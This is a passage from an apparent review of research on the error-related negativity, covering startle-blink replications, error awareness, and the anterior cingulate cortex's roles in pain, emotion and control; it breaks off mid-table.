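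The researchers played the noise after half of all errors, because people made only about 23 errors each and a lower rate would have left very few blinks to measure. But people might then become tense after errors because they had learned to expect the noise. To control for this, the researchers also played it at the same rate after correct responses that immediately followed an error, and after 4% of other correct responses, where it was hard to predict. Blinks were larger after errors than in either of these two conditions, which did not differ reliably from each other.

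Two later experiments found the same thing. Riesel, Weinberg and colleagues, in *Time Course of Error-Potentiated Startle and its Relationship to Error-Related Brain Activity* (2013), tested 32 students and played the noise either 300 or 800 ms after the response. Blinks were about 22% larger after errors than after correct responses, and the difference appeared at both delays. The defensive response therefore lasts at least 800 ms, well beyond the ERN.

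The other experiment came from outside Hajcak's group. *An Open Science Electrophysiology Study of Anxiety and Error Monitoring* (Lewis, 2013), an undergraduate thesis at Reed College, repeated the 2008 experiment with 30 students for the Reproducibility Project, a large effort to repeat published psychology experiments. The noise was slightly quieter, at 99 decibels. Blinks were again larger after errors than after either kind of correct response.

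Across the three experiments, errors and correct responses differed by about 0.45 to 0.7 standard deviations, depending on the comparison. That is consistent for such small samples, and it supports the conclusion that errors evoke a defensive response. It does not show that every error does so in ordinary life, because all three experiments used students and followed half of the errors with a very loud noise. By a rough calculation from the 2008 design, about 40% of the noises came after errors, although only about 10% of trials were errors. Hajcak and Foti acknowledged that the noises might have made errors unusually aversive and suggested asking participants how they felt about their mistakes with and without the noises.

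To check whether the noises affected the ERN, they had a separate group of 36 people do the same task in silence. That group's average ERN was −3.32 µV, almost the same as the −3.54 µV in the main experiment. This suggests that the noises had little effect on the ERN, but it can't show whether they affected the defensive response, because measuring a startle blink requires startling people.

### Whether the ERN predicts the blink

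*Errors Are Aversive* is named for the larger blinks after errors, but much of its influence came from a second finding, that people with larger ERNs tended to show a larger increase in startle after errors. Hajcak and Foti subtracted each person's average blink after correct responses from their average blink after errors, then correlated the difference with the voltage of their ERN. The correlation was −0.38, which is negative because a larger ERN is a more negative voltage. The error positivity was not related to the increase in startle (r = −0.04). Hajcak and Foti concluded that the ERN predicts how aversive errors are to different people, and suggested that it might help activate the body's defences.

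The larger blinks are not enough to support that conclusion, because everyone in a group could respond defensively to errors while the size of their ERNs depended on something else, such as how thoroughly they identified the arrows. The evidence for it was also imprecise from the start. A correlation of −0.38 means the ERN accounted for about 14% of the variation in the startle increase (0.38² ≈ 0.14), and with 31 people the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.65 to −0.03.

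Riesel and colleagues, whose team included Hajcak, found a non-significant correlation of only −0.13. They then split their participants at the median ERN. The correlation was −0.60 among the 16 people with larger ERNs and −0.03 among the other 16. They suggested that the relationship might hold only in people with large ERNs, but they described the analysis as exploratory and urged caution because the groups were so small. Their caution was justified, since the data do not clearly show that the two groups differed (a standard test of the difference between the correlations gives a p-value of about 0.09).

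The same experiment did find a link between startle and slow brain rhythms, in the ranges called delta and theta. People with a larger increase in these rhythms after errors also had larger increases in startle, with correlations of 0.41 and 0.44. So the blink may be related to some part of the brain's response to errors that the average voltage doesn't reflect. Other laboratories would have to repeat this result before it could replace the original finding.

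When Moser and colleagues reanalyzed the 2008 data without one participant, the correlation weakened from −0.38 to −0.07. Two of them, Jason Moser and Nick Yeung, had worked with Hajcak on the 2005 experiments about costly errors. The team objected to the claim that a large ERN in anxious people is a stronger response to threat, but did not deny that emotion and motivation matter to the ERN. They argued that if the claim were true, people with larger ERNs should also have larger bodily reactions to errors, and the evidence from sweating, heart rate and startle did not show this.

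The replication by Lewis had the same weakness. The correlation there was −0.28, in the same direction as the original but not significant. Its dependence on one person is clear from the formula for a correlation:

r = Σ zₓ zᵧ / (n − 1)

For each person, zₓ is the distance of their ERN from the group average, in standard deviations, and zᵧ is the same for their increase in startle. The formula multiplies the two for each person and adds up the products. One participant had an ERN 2.98 standard deviations below the average and a startle increase 2.95 above it. With 30 people, that person alone contributes

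(−2.98 × 2.95) / 29 ≈ −0.30

The total was −0.28, so the other 29 people together contributed almost nothing. Lewis also split the group by ERN size, as Riesel and colleagues had done, and found a correlation of −0.64 among people with larger ERNs. This correlation also almost disappeared without the extreme participant.

Without the participants who had both a very large ERN and a very strong startle response, the two measures were hardly related in the 2008 sample or in Lewis's. If the ERN measured how aversive errors are, the relationship should also appear among everyone else. There is still a case for keeping the extreme participants in the analysis, because the theory predicts that someone with a very large ERN will have a very strong startle response, and removing inconvenient participants after seeing the data can make many real effects vanish.

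The Reproducibility Project included this replication in the overall results it published in 2015. FORRT's *Errors Are Aversive*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists the outcome as failed and quotes the replicators, who called their work a failure to replicate "but with extremely similar results". Both descriptions are fair, because the replicators reproduced the ERN and the larger blinks but not the correlation, which they had chosen as the main result to test. Even if the true correlation were −0.38, a study of 30 people would have only about a 55% chance of finding a significant one, so missing it once is weak evidence against it.

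Combining the three experiments makes the link look a little stronger. The average of −0.38, −0.13 and −0.28, weighted by sample size, is about −0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.45 to −0.06. This suggests a modest relationship, but one person in each of two samples produced most of it, and averaging does not remove their influence. The experiments also scored the ERN slightly differently, since Riesel and colleagues subtracted the voltage after correct responses and Hajcak and Foti did not.

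Noise in the measurements could, however, hide a real relationship. The 2008 experiment had an average of only about nine usable blinks after errors per person, and the ERN is noisy as well. Random error in two measures pulls the correlation between them towards zero, multiplying it by √(Rₓ × Rᵧ), where each R is a measure's reliability, the share of its variation that reflects real differences between people. If the ERN had a reliability of 0.7 and the startle increase 0.5, a true correlation of −0.5 would appear as −0.5 × √(0.7 × 0.5) ≈ −0.30. Nobody has shown convincingly that the ERN and defensive responses are related, but the experiments do not rule out a relationship.

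Lewis also tried to change both the startle blink and the ERN in the same people. In one condition, participants gained two points for a fast correct response and lost one for an error. In the other, they gained at most one point and lost two for an error. Blinks after errors averaged 15.9 µV under the harsher rules and 12.6 µV under the milder ones, but the ERN did not change reliably. This is weak evidence that defence can change without the ERN, because the extra startle after errors compared with correct responses did not change reliably either, and the order of the two conditions affected the results. The lack of any effect on the ERN is also hard to reconcile with the 2005 finding that the ERN is larger when errors have worse consequences.

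These correlations all compare different people, so they do not show whether a person blinks more strongly after errors that produce a larger ERN. If the ERN helps activate the body's defences, as Hajcak and Foti suggested, the relationship should also hold across each person's errors. Testing this would require many more errors per person, since both measures are noisy on a single trial.

A larger replication is under way, again as part of #EEGManyLabs, with Hajcak and Foti on the team. The journal *Cortex* has accepted the plan for *Revisiting Defensive Motivation and the Error-Related Negativity*, but no results appear to be available yet. The researchers will combine data from several sites to estimate the size of the ERN, the increase in startle and the relationship between them. They would need about 110 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.26, or about 460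 if the true value is closer to the −0.13 that Riesel and colleagues found.

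## Unnoticed errors and reported distress, 2001 to 2013

Sweating and startle blinks show that the body reacts to mistakes, but not that the person feels anything when the ERN occurs. Researchers can test this by looking at errors that people don't notice. If the ERN appears in full after a mistake the person didn't notice, it can hardly be a bad feeling about having made that mistake. But people nearly always notice when they press the wrong key, so researchers needed a different kind of mistake.

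### Looking the wrong way

In *Error-related brain potentials are differentially related to awareness of response errors*, Nieuwenhuis, Ridderinkhof and colleagues (2001) gave fifteen students in Amsterdam an antisaccade task. A saccade is a quick jump of the eyes. The students looked at a dot surrounded by four squares. When a white circle flashed in one square, they had to look at the opposite square as fast as they could, which is difficult because a sudden flash draws the eyes automatically.

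An eye tracker recorded where the students looked. One second after the flash, a cross appeared in the correct square, and they pressed the space bar if they thought they had looked towards the flash. The researchers counted an error as noticed only if the student pressed the bar. The students looked the wrong way on 18.6% of the trials analysed and failed to report 60% of these errors. They reported an error after a correct eye movement on only 1.5% of trials.

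The ERN peaked about 80 ms after the eyes began to move, and its size did not differ reliably between noticed and unnoticed errors. The error positivity (Pe) was much smaller after unnoticed errors. Students slowed down only after errors they had noticed. After a noticed error, their next correct eye movement began 349 ms after the flash, compared with 321 ms after an unnoticed error and 323 ms on correct trials overall.

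Even so, the students corrected about 97% of their errors. They corrected unnoticed errors sooner (200 ms after the eyes began to move) than noticed ones (314 ms). One part of error monitoring, correcting the mistake, therefore seems to work without awareness. But the correction may not have depended on detecting an error. The students already intended to look at the opposite square, so the brain could have carried out that plan late.

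The ERN finding is less secure than it looks. With 15 people, the experiment had slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Also, "unnoticed" means only that students did not report the error about a second later. They might have been aware of it briefly, or suspected it without being sure enough to press the bar. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues acknowledged that a yes-or-no answer was too crude to capture such doubts, and suggested that partly noticed errors might explain the small Pe that remained.

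### Guesses and half-noticed errors

Other experiments found a smaller ERN after unnoticed errors. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues describe one by Scheffers and Coles, who made the letters in a flanker task faint and had people rate each response from "sure incorrect" to "sure correct". The ERN was small when people were sure that a wrong response was right, and large when they were sure that a right response was wrong. According to *Error awareness and the insula*, a 2013 review, researchers long assumed that awareness made no difference to the ERN, but began to doubt this after further experiments, including another antisaccade study, found that the two can vary together.

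The way researchers sort errors can hide a real difference. Suppose that a share p of the errors labelled "noticed" are really unnoticed ones that people reported by guessing, and a share q of those labelled "unnoticed" are ones that people noticed but did not report. Then:

measured difference = (1 − p − q) × true difference

If the ERN is really 4 µV larger after noticed errors than after unnoticed ones, and p = 0.05 and q = 0.45, the measured difference is only 2 µV. In the antisaccade experiment p was probably small, because people rarely reported errors they had not made. But people who report an error only when they are sure will leave many half-noticed errors in the "unnoticed" group, which makes q larger.

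Shalgi and Deouell addressed this problem in 2012 by having people bet money on whether they had responded correctly. Across all trials, the ERN was about the same size for noticed and unnoticed errors. But when confident participants bet heavily that a wrong response was right, the voltage did not differ from the usual dip after correct responses. So the ERN after unnoticed errors may come largely from errors people only partly noticed.

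The ERN can also differ between noticed and unnoticed errors even if awareness has no effect on it. Someone who misreads a faint letter has the wrong idea of the correct response, so a comparator detects no mismatch and the person has no reason to suspect an error. The missing information explains both the small ERN and the lack of awareness. This explanation is less likely in the antisaccade task, where people's quick corrections show that they knew where to look.

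Guessing too early can have a similar effect. Someone who presses the wrong key and only then identifies the stimulus will realise the mistake, and the conflict model predicts a large ERN here too. These errors would be easier to notice and followed by larger ERNs even if the ERN played no part in noticing them.

Averaging can also hide a difference. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Error-related negativity and error awareness in a Go/No-go task*, found no significant difference in the ERN between noticed and unnoticed errors, but the theta rhythm, at 4 to 8 cycles per second, was stronger after noticed ones. The evidence supports the conclusion that an ERN can follow errors people don't report, at least when the brain has the information it needs to detect them, but not that the early response is unrelated to awareness.

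### How evidence of an error builds up

The Pe is more consistently linked to awareness. It might reflect either the decision that an error has occurred or the evidence for that decision. Steinhauser and Yeung (2010), in *Decision Processes in Human Performance Monitoring*, distinguished between these possibilities by varying how much evidence people needed before they reported an error.

Sixteen people judged which of two boxes of black and white dots was brighter, then had one second to press a key if they thought they had been wrong. They earned 2 points, worth a penny each, for every correct judgement about their own accuracy. Under strict rules, they lost 10 points for reporting an error they hadn't made and 2 for missing a real one. Under lenient rules, the penalties were reversed.

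Let p be the probability that the response was wrong, F the penalty for a false report and M the penalty for a missed error. Reporting an error earns 2p − F(1 − p) on average, and staying silent earns 2(1 − p) − Mp. Reporting therefore pays better when

p > (2 + F) / (4 + F + M)

The threshold is 12/16 = 75% under the strict rules and 4/16 = 25% under the lenient ones. If the Pe reflected the judgment that an error occurred, it should be about the same size for every reported error, and larger overall under the lenient rules because people report more errors. If it reflects the evidence for an error, it should be larger for errors reported under the strict rules, because only strong evidence passes the higher threshold.

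| | Strict rules | Lenient rules |
|---|---|---|
| Errors reported | 43.3% | 82.1% |
| Correct responses reported as errors | 4.6% | 21.0% |
| Pe, reported errors (µV) | 4.64 | 1.43 |
| Pe, all errors (µV) | 2.46 | 0.97 |

The Pe for reported errors was over three times as large under the strict rules, as the evidence account predicts. The last row fits the account less well, since the average evidence across all errors should not depend on the penalties. But the rules changed the Pe more for reported errors than for all errors, so the increase across all errors can't explain the whole result. Steinhauser and Yeung also estimated the Pe on single trials by combining many electrodes. These estimates separated reported from missed errors with a score of 0.62, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

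The ERN did not change reliably with the rules. Under the strict rules, it was somewhat larger for reported errors than for missed ones, but the reported errors were also faster (about 376 ms versus 436 ms), as would be expected if many of them were premature guesses.

In their review *Understanding neural signals of post-decisional performance monitoring*, Desender, Ridderinkhof and Murphy (2021) argue that the Pe is the accumulation of evidence itself, continuing after the response. This evidence can concern more than whether the response was wrong. In Löschner and Steinhauser's *Right but Still Lousy* (2025), people did a task in several stages, and a mistake at an earlier stage could spoil the result even if the last response was correct. A Pe followed these correct but unsuccessful responses too. This brings the Pe closer to valence, because it seems to reflect how badly things turned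 out for the person. But the brain could evaluate an outcome this way without the person feeling distressed.

### Noticing an error without an ERN

If the ERN were the feeling that alerts people to their mistakes, they should have trouble noticing mistakes without it. Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error-Related Negativity*, using a flanker task with three possible responses. On a third of trials, a meaningless pattern replaced the central letter, so participants couldn't know the correct response. But they knew that the outer letters always called for a wrong one, so if they responded to those letters, they could work out that they had made an error.

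The 21 people who were good at this reported 82% of such errors. The voltage during the ERN period differed from that after correct responses by only −0.08 µV, which could easily be chance, but the Pe was clear, at 2.43 µV. People can apparently become aware of an error by reasoning from what they know, without an early error signal.

The experiment has weaknesses. Dumsky and colleagues left another 12 people out of the main analysis because they rarely noticed these errors. No responses were correct when the central letter was missing, so the researchers had to compare the errors with correct responses from trials where it appeared briefly. When they instead used trials where it appeared for longer, they found a significant negative difference of −0.55 µV. They attribute this to differences between the two sets of correct trials, which is plausible, but the result makes the absence of an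 ERN less certain.

Evidence from brain damage supports the same conclusion. *Impaired rapid error monitoring but intact error signaling* reports that people with damage to the rostral ACC, which lies in front of the dorsal ACC, had impaired early error monitoring but could still report their errors.

### Frustration in the scanner

Participants in these experiments were not asked how their errors felt. Spunt, Lieberman and colleagues (2012) asked about this in *The Phenomenology of Error Processing*, while using functional MRI to measure activity in the dorsal ACC. They used a stop-signal task, in which participants pressed a key to show which way an arrow pointed, but a tone on a quarter of trials signaled them not to press. A computer adjusted the delay before the tone so that people failed to stop about half the time.

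After every 16 trials, participants rated how frustrated and anxious they had been, and how unpleasant the trials were, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). They also rated their attention and effort. Some blocks had no stop signals, for comparison. Average frustration was 2.42 in blocks with stop signals and 1.36 in blocks without them. Anxiety and unpleasantness were each about half a point higher in blocks with stop signals. The task bothered people, but not much, since 3 on the scale meant "slightly".

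The analysis included 15 of the 21 people scanned. The dorsal ACC responded more to failed stops than to successful ones, and its response to failures was stronger in blocks that people rated as more frustrating. Frustration did not predict its response to successful stops or ordinary key presses. Anxiety and unpleasantness did not reliably predict its response to any kind of trial, but fewer people reported these feelings, which made a link harder to detect.

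People were more frustrated in blocks where they made more errors, so the researchers repeated the analysis, controlling for the number of errors, the speed of the wrong response, the delay before the tone, and reported attention and effort. The link with frustration remained when they searched only the dorsal ACC, though in a much smaller area. It was not significant when they searched the whole brain, which requires stronger evidence because a chance result could appear in many more places.

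Spunt and colleagues concluded that activity in the dorsal ACC after an error "feels like frustration". Their results show that the response to errors varies with what people say they feel, which sweating and startle cannot show. But the correlation doesn't show what causes what. The response might produce frustration, or people who are already frustrated might respond more strongly to their next error. Caring more about the task during some blocks could also increase both the response and the frustration.

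The ratings also don't establish when people felt frustrated. Each rating covered a whole block, with perhaps two failed stops, and people might have judged their frustration partly by remembering how badly they had done. Functional MRI is too slow to separate ACC activity in the first 100 ms after an error from activity over the next second. The frustration could therefore accompany the Pe or later brooding, and the ERN could still occur without being felt.

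Spunt and colleagues also excluded two participants because they reported almost no frustration. This made sense for their purpose, since ratings that hardly vary can't track anything, but these participants could have told us most about whether monitoring needs distress. If their dorsal ACC responded normally to errors, that would suggest that the response doesn't require frustration.

### Whether something so early can be felt

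The argument that people do not feel the ERN is partly about timing. The ERN peaks about 50 ms after a wrong key press, whereas the brain activity most closely tied to noticing the error comes 200 ms or more after the key press. If people must notice an error before they can feel bad about it, the ERN comes too early to be that feeling. In that case, it must be either a non-affective process or an affective one that the person does not yet feel.

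Defenders of an emotional ERN do not dispute its timing. Hajcak (2012), in *What We've Learned From Mistakes*, gives the same 50 ms peak but argues that the evidence increasingly links the ERN to motivation and affect. The weaker step in the case against an emotional ERN is the assumption that people must notice an error before they can feel bad about it. A person might feel briefly uneasy before knowing why, and Nieuwenhuis and colleagues asked people only whether they had looked the wrong way, not whether anything had felt bad. The moment of awareness is also hard to date. Klein, Ullsperger and Danielmeier (2013) point out in *Assessing error awareness without relying on introspective judgment?* that all studies of error awareness rely on people signalling their own errors, which shows that they became aware of an error before they reported it, but not exactly when.

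Even if both steps hold, the ERN might be an early stage in producing a feeling, just as the brain's first response to a sound is part of hearing even though it begins before the person hears anything. But the ERN would then be at most a contributor to distress, and if people really do have large ERNs after errors they never notice, it often produces none.

Defenders can also reply that affect does not have to be conscious. On this view, the brain can register an error as bad and begin to prepare the body for threat before the person feels anything, or even if they never do. The timing doesn't rule this out, but defenders who make this reply give up the claim that the ERN is felt distress. They also need a way to distinguish unfelt affect from ordinary computation, because the prediction error in Holroyd and Coles's model also represents an outcome as worse than expected.

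A defensive response would be a good way to tell them apart, but the link between the ERN and the startle blink is weak. Dumsky and colleagues cite several studies in which changes in heart rate, pupil size or sweating after errors were related to whether people noticed the errors, although not every study found this. These bodily reactions might even come before awareness and contribute to it. Measuring the startle blink after unnoticed errors in an antisaccade task would be a more direct test. A stronger blink after those errors than after correct eye movements would be good evidence of a defensive response that people do not connect with any mistake.

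## Errors, pain and distress in the cingulate cortex, from 2000 on

Luu and colleagues began their argument that the ERN is emotional with its likely source, the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC), which is also involved in pain and distress. For this argument to hold, the same ACC cells would have to perform the same function in both errors and distress, which is a stronger requirement than both involving the ACC somewhere.

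### A cognitive part and an emotional part

In *Cognitive and emotional influences in anterior cingulate cortex*, Bush, Luu and Posner (2000) argued that thinking and emotion occupy separate parts of the ACC, with a "cognitive" division above the corpus callosum and an "affective" division in front of and below it. The cognitive division connects strongly with the side of the frontal lobe and with areas that prepare movement. The affective division connects to the amygdala and to regions that regulate the heart, the gut and hormones.

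To support this, they plotted 132 changes in activity from 64 brain-imaging studies. Demanding tasks mostly activated the upper, cognitive division, and emotional tasks mostly activated the lower, affective one. In a more direct test, nine volunteers counted the words on a screen. The word was sometimes a misleading number, such as "three" written four times, and sometimes an upsetting word, such as "murder". The misleading numbers activated the cognitive division, and the upsetting words activated the affective one.

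On this map the ERN, which most researchers trace to the dorsal ACC, comes from the cognitive division, so its location gives no reason to call it emotional. Bush and colleagues nevertheless proposed that people evaluate an error emotionally as they detect it, and that this evaluation varies with how distressing the error is. They based this partly on the larger ERNs that Luu's group had found in distressed students early in a session.

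Shackman, Salomons and colleagues (2011) included pain, which that review had left out, and reached a different conclusion in *The Integration of Negative Affect, Pain, and Cognitive Control*. They collected 380 peaks of activation from 192 experiments with nearly 3,000 participants. The experiments had induced fear, anger or disgust, caused physical pain, or used tasks such as the flanker task that require people to overcome an automatic response. They mapped where the peaks clustered for each of these three kinds of experiment, and the three maps overlapped in one large area of the anterior midcingulate cortex, which is part of the cognitive division in the older scheme.

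They also compared how often each kind of experiment activated the two divisions. Cognitive control tasks activated the cognitive division more often, by odds of 4.8 to 1, as the older scheme predicts. But pain did too, by 4.9 to 1, and negative affect activated the two divisions about equally (1.1 to 1).

The disagreement is partly about what counts as emotion. Shackman and colleagues excluded experiments in which people only looked at facial expressions or read taboo words, because these tasks rarely produce a clear feeling. Reading the word "murder" on a screen probably doesn't frighten anyone, so some of the older evidence may concern how people process emotional words more than how they feel.

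The two divisions still differ somewhat. Only negative affect consistently activated the lowest part of the ACC, beneath the front of the corpus callosum. *Performance monitoring and the medial prefrontal cortex* (van Noordt and Segalowitz, 2012) describes an experiment in which punishment increased the response to errors in the lower, ventromedial part of the frontal lobes but not in the dorsal part. The added emotional response to a punished error may therefore arise largely outside the ERN's main source.

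### The adaptive control hypothesis

To explain the overlap, Shackman and colleagues proposed that pain, negative affect and demanding tasks all pose the same problem of how to act when the best action is uncertain. An animal that notices a predator must freeze or run, and a person in a flanker task must press one of two keys while the outer arrows point towards the wrong one. According to their adaptive control hypothesis, the anterior midcingulate cortex receives information about how likely and how severe a punishment is, and uses it to bias the choice of action.

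The region's connections suit this role. It receives pain signals from the spinal cord through the thalamus and exchanges signals with the amygdala. It also contains an area that helps plan movements and, in monkeys, controls the frowning muscle that Lindström studied. Monkeys with damage to this part of the cingulate are less reluctant than other monkeys to reach for food above a moving toy snake.

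If the hypothesis is right, the overlap is weak evidence that errors feel bad. Pain and errors would both engage the region because both call for a change in behaviour, and an error could do so without feeling bad. Shackman and colleagues credit Nick Yeung and co-workers with a more ambitious version, offered as speculation, in which the signals that trigger control, such as the conflict signal in Yeung's model, are the computational basis of negative affect. That would connect errors closely to emotion, but it is a proposal about what negative affect consists of, and the overlap does not test it.

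Some of the support for the hypothesis has weakened. Shackman and colleagues cited Hajcak and Foti's link between the ERN and the startle blink, but that link depended heavily on one participant. It is also unclear whether the region responds specifically to bad events. Shackman and colleagues cited a meta-analysis in which both rewards and punishments activated it, so it may respond to anything that matters for deciding what to do next.

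Shackman and colleagues acknowledged that their case relied on indirect inferences, and direct tests have been slow to arrive. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), a team that included Shackman, studied 23 adults who faced painful heat, threats of shock and a control task. In presenting that study, *Neural Mechanisms of Adaptive Control in the Anterior Mid-Cingulate Cortex* still described the evidence as limited.

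### Why overlap is weak evidence of a shared feeling

Functional MRI measures activity in small blocks of tissue called voxels. A fairly typical voxel, 3.1 mm wide, 3.1 mm high and 5 mm thick, has a volume of about 48 mm³. Human cortex has very roughly 25,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, so a voxel full of cortex holds about 1.2 million of them. If some of these neurons respond to pain and others to errors, the voxel will respond to both even if no single neuron does.

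Combining data from different people blurs the maps further, because about half of people have an additional fold in this part of the brain, which moves the neighbouring areas. When Brent Vogt (2005) compared pain and emotion in each subregion of the cingulate cortex, he found that the patterns of activity "do not simply overlap". Shackman and colleagues accepted that the three functions might be separate at a finer scale than their maps could show.

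Even a perfect overlap would leave a problem of logic. Concluding that someone feels distress because their dorsal ACC is active is a reverse inference, an inference from brain activity back to a mental state. Its strength depends on how often the region is active without that state. Writing A for activity and D for distress, Bayes' rule gives:

P(D | A) = P(A | D) P(D) / [P(A | D) P(D) + P(A | not D) P(not D)]

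Suppose that half of all tasks cause distress, and that the region is active in 80% of those. If it is also active in 60% of the tasks that cause no distress, then

P(D | A) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 0.57

Seeing the activity raises the probability of distress only from 50% to 57%. If the region were active in just 10% of the tasks without distress, the probability would rise to 89%. These numbers are invented, but the dorsal ACC is probably closer to the first case, because many ordinary tasks activate it. Spunt and colleagues avoided part of this problem by asking people how frustrated they were.

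*Distraction and cognitive control independently impact parietal and prefrontal response to pain* (2023) combined painful stimulation with the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word that spells a different colour. The task increased the response of the dorsal ACC to pain but did not change how sensitive people were to the pain.

### Telling pain, control and negative emotion apart

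Researchers can get more information from a scan by looking at the pattern of activity across many voxels. Two tasks may activate a region equally strongly but produce different patterns within it.

Kragel and colleagues (2018) used this approach in *Generalizable representations of pain, cognitive control, and negative emotion in medial frontal cortex*. They combined 18 studies of 15 people each, for a total of 270. Six studies concerned pain, six control and six negative emotion, and each group included several tasks. The pain studies, for example, used heat, pressure and stimulation of the gut, so the researchers could look for patterns that different kinds of pain share but that control and emotion do not.

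They found such patterns for pain in the anterior midcingulate cortex, for control in parts of the dorsal midcingulate, and for negative emotion mainly in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which is lower down and further forward. The result counts against one process accounting for all the activity in the overlap, though the three could still share some component. It also gives the older division some support, since the clearest pattern for negative emotion was near its affective part.

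Whole-brain patterns of activity can also separate these states. *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation* (2020) tested an existing "signature" of pain on 18 studies of the same design. The signature correctly classified 73% of the responses to pain as pain, and 92% of the responses to control tasks and negative emotion as not pain. Chang, Gianaros and colleagues (2015), in *A Sensitive and Specific Neural Signature for Picture-Induced Negative Affect*, trained a different signature on people looking at unpleasant pictures. In 61 new people it distinguished strong from weak negative emotion with 93.5% accuracy, and it did not respond to pain. No single brain system was necessary or sufficient for this signature to work, which is a further reason not to infer distress from the dorsal ACC alone.

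None of these studies tested which pattern brain activity during an error most resembles. Researchers could apply the signatures for pain and negative emotion to scans taken during errors and correct responses. If errors did hurt mildly, the signatures should respond more strongly to errors than to correct responses.

### Recordings from single neurons

Some people with severe epilepsy have electrodes in their brains for a week or more while doctors look for the source of their seizures. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Single-Neuron Correlates of Error Monitoring*, recorded from such patients during a Stroop task without feedback. *The Hospitalist* (2019) reports that there were 29 patients, and that 12 other people provided scalp recordings for comparison.

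The researchers found neurons that changed their firing when the patient made an error. Some were in the dorsal ACC and others in the pre-supplementary motor area, another proposed source of the ERN. On individual trials, their firing was related to the size of the ERN recorded inside the brain. In the dorsal ACC, a closer match between the firing and the ERN predicted how much the patient slowed down afterwards. In his doctoral thesis, Fu adds that these error neurons were separate from the neurons that responded to conflict, which the conflict model of the ERN does not easily explain.

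The signal appeared in the motor region about 50 ms before it appeared in the dorsal ACC. *On the Comparison Between the Nc/CRN and the Ne/ERN*, a 2022 review of recordings inside the brain, reports the same order across several experiments. This weakens the argument from location, because if an area that prepares movements detects the error first, we can infer little about how detection begins from the ACC's role in pain. That role may still matter for what happens after detection.

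Fu and colleagues (2022), in *The geometry of domain-general performance monitoring in the human medial frontal cortex*, later recorded from neurons in patients doing two tasks with three types of conflict. Neurons that signalled errors, conflict and the probability of conflict were mixed together, so a brain scan would have shown one active region. Some of these neurons signalled them in one task only and others in both.

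The affective division contains similar neurons. *Conflict monitoring mechanism at the single-neuron level* (2018) describes recordings from the ventral ACC of 12 patients with epilepsy or mood disorders. The firing of these neurons depended on whether the current trial involved conflict. This doesn't refute the older division, because the conflict involved emotional faces.

Neurons in the dorsal ACC also respond to bad news that is not an error. Williams, Bush and colleagues recorded 134 neurons in five psychiatric patients during brain surgery (*Human anterior cingulate neurons and the integration of monetary reward with motor responses*, 2004). The patients moved a joystick for money. Five dollar signs meant they should repeat the previous movement for the usual reward, three dollar signs meant they should change direction for a smaller reward, and a double arrow meant they should change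 direction for the usual reward.

About 32% of the neurons became more active when the reward fell, compared with 16% when only the direction changed. Very few responded when the reward returned to normal after a larger one and no change of direction was needed, but only one patient did this part of the task. The neurons therefore seem to register an outcome as bad mainly when it calls for a different action, much as the adaptive control hypothesis proposes.

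These experiments did not include painful stimuli. Shackman and colleagues cite other recordings in which human midcingulate neurons responded to pain or its anticipation, but researchers would have to test both pain and errors in the same patients to find out whether the same neurons respond to both.

### Patients with damage to the cingulate cortex

Scans and recordings show which cells are active, but only damage or some other disruption can show whether people need them. Damage confined to the dorsal ACC is extremely rare, because the arteries that supply it also supply much of the surrounding cortex, so most studies have fewer than ten patients. Still, even one patient who caught errors normally without a working dorsal ACC would be strong evidence that the region is not necessary. But many of these patients have damage on only one side, and the intact side may be enough to catch errors.

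Swick and Turken (2002) studied one patient with damage to the left ACC. The patient's ERN was much smaller than normal, while the brain's response to conflict was larger. The patient also corrected fewer errors than healthy people. The case suggests that the ERN depends on the ACC, and that damage there may impair correction. But *Anterior cingulate cortex and cognitive control* describes two patients who still had an ERN despite damage on one side of the brain that included the ACC.

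Fellows and Farah (2005) gave the Stroop task and another cognitive control task to four patients with damage to the dorsal ACC. The patients handled conflict normally, slowed down normally after errors, and could favour speed or accuracy when asked. Fellows and Farah did not record the ERN or test whether the patients noticed their errors. Gläscher and colleagues (2012) cite the study as a case where evidence from patients with brain damage did not confirm what brain scans had suggested.

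In *Dorsal medial prefrontal cortex plays a necessary role in rapid error prediction*, Modirrousta and Fellows (2008) studied five stroke patients. Three had damage only on the left, and two had damage on both sides that extended well beyond the ACC. The researchers concluded that people need the dorsal medial prefrontal cortex to predict errors quickly. But the patients tested for awareness of their errors, most of whom had damage on one side, could still recognise their mistakes.

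Damage in front of the ERN's main proposed source can also reduce the ERN. Stemmer and colleagues (2004) found severely reduced ERNs in patients with damage to the rostral ACC and nearby cortex. The patients in *Impaired rapid error monitoring but intact error signaling* had similar damage but could still report their errors. Martin Maier and colleagues had seven of them say aloud when they made an error in a flanker task. Healthy people became more accurate on the trial after an error, but the patients did not.

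Maier and colleagues suggest that the dorsal source of the ERN depends on input from the rostral ACC, perhaps because the rostral part evaluates how bad an error is. If so, the ERN depends on a kind of emotional evaluation, and people may need that evaluation in order to improve after an error, even if they can notice the error without it. Seven patients with damage of different extents are too few to establish this. The damage might also have directly impaired the patients' ability to adjust after an error.

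None of these experiments was designed to measure how much errors upset the patients. The best evidence on distress comes from cingulotomy, in which surgeons destroy a small part of the cingulate cortex on each side to treat severe pain, depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). According to Bush and colleagues, the effects of such lesions include a striking "lack of distress". In 1962 the surgeons Eldon Foltz and Lowell White reported that after a related operation for pain, patients often still felt the pain but were less bothered by it. These clinical observations had no comparison groups, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the surgery.

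Sheth, Mian and colleagues (2012), in *Human Dorsal Anterior Cingulate Cortex Neurons Mediate Ongoing Behavioral Adaptation*, tested patients with OCD before a lesion to part of their dorsal ACC, and tested four of them again immediately afterwards. In each trial, patients saw three numbers and picked the one that differed from the other two. The patients made errors on 1.4% of trials before the lesion, and the four who were retested made errors on 1.3%. Before the lesion, patients responded faster when a trial was about as difficult as the one before it, but this adjustment disappeared afterwards. These results show that people can perform a task well without part of their dorsal ACC, but the patients made too few errors to show whether they noticed or corrected them.

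The patients in the joystick experiment did much worse. Williams and colleagues tested three of them after cingulotomy:

| Instruction | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|
| Usual reward, same direction | 0.4% | 1.0% |
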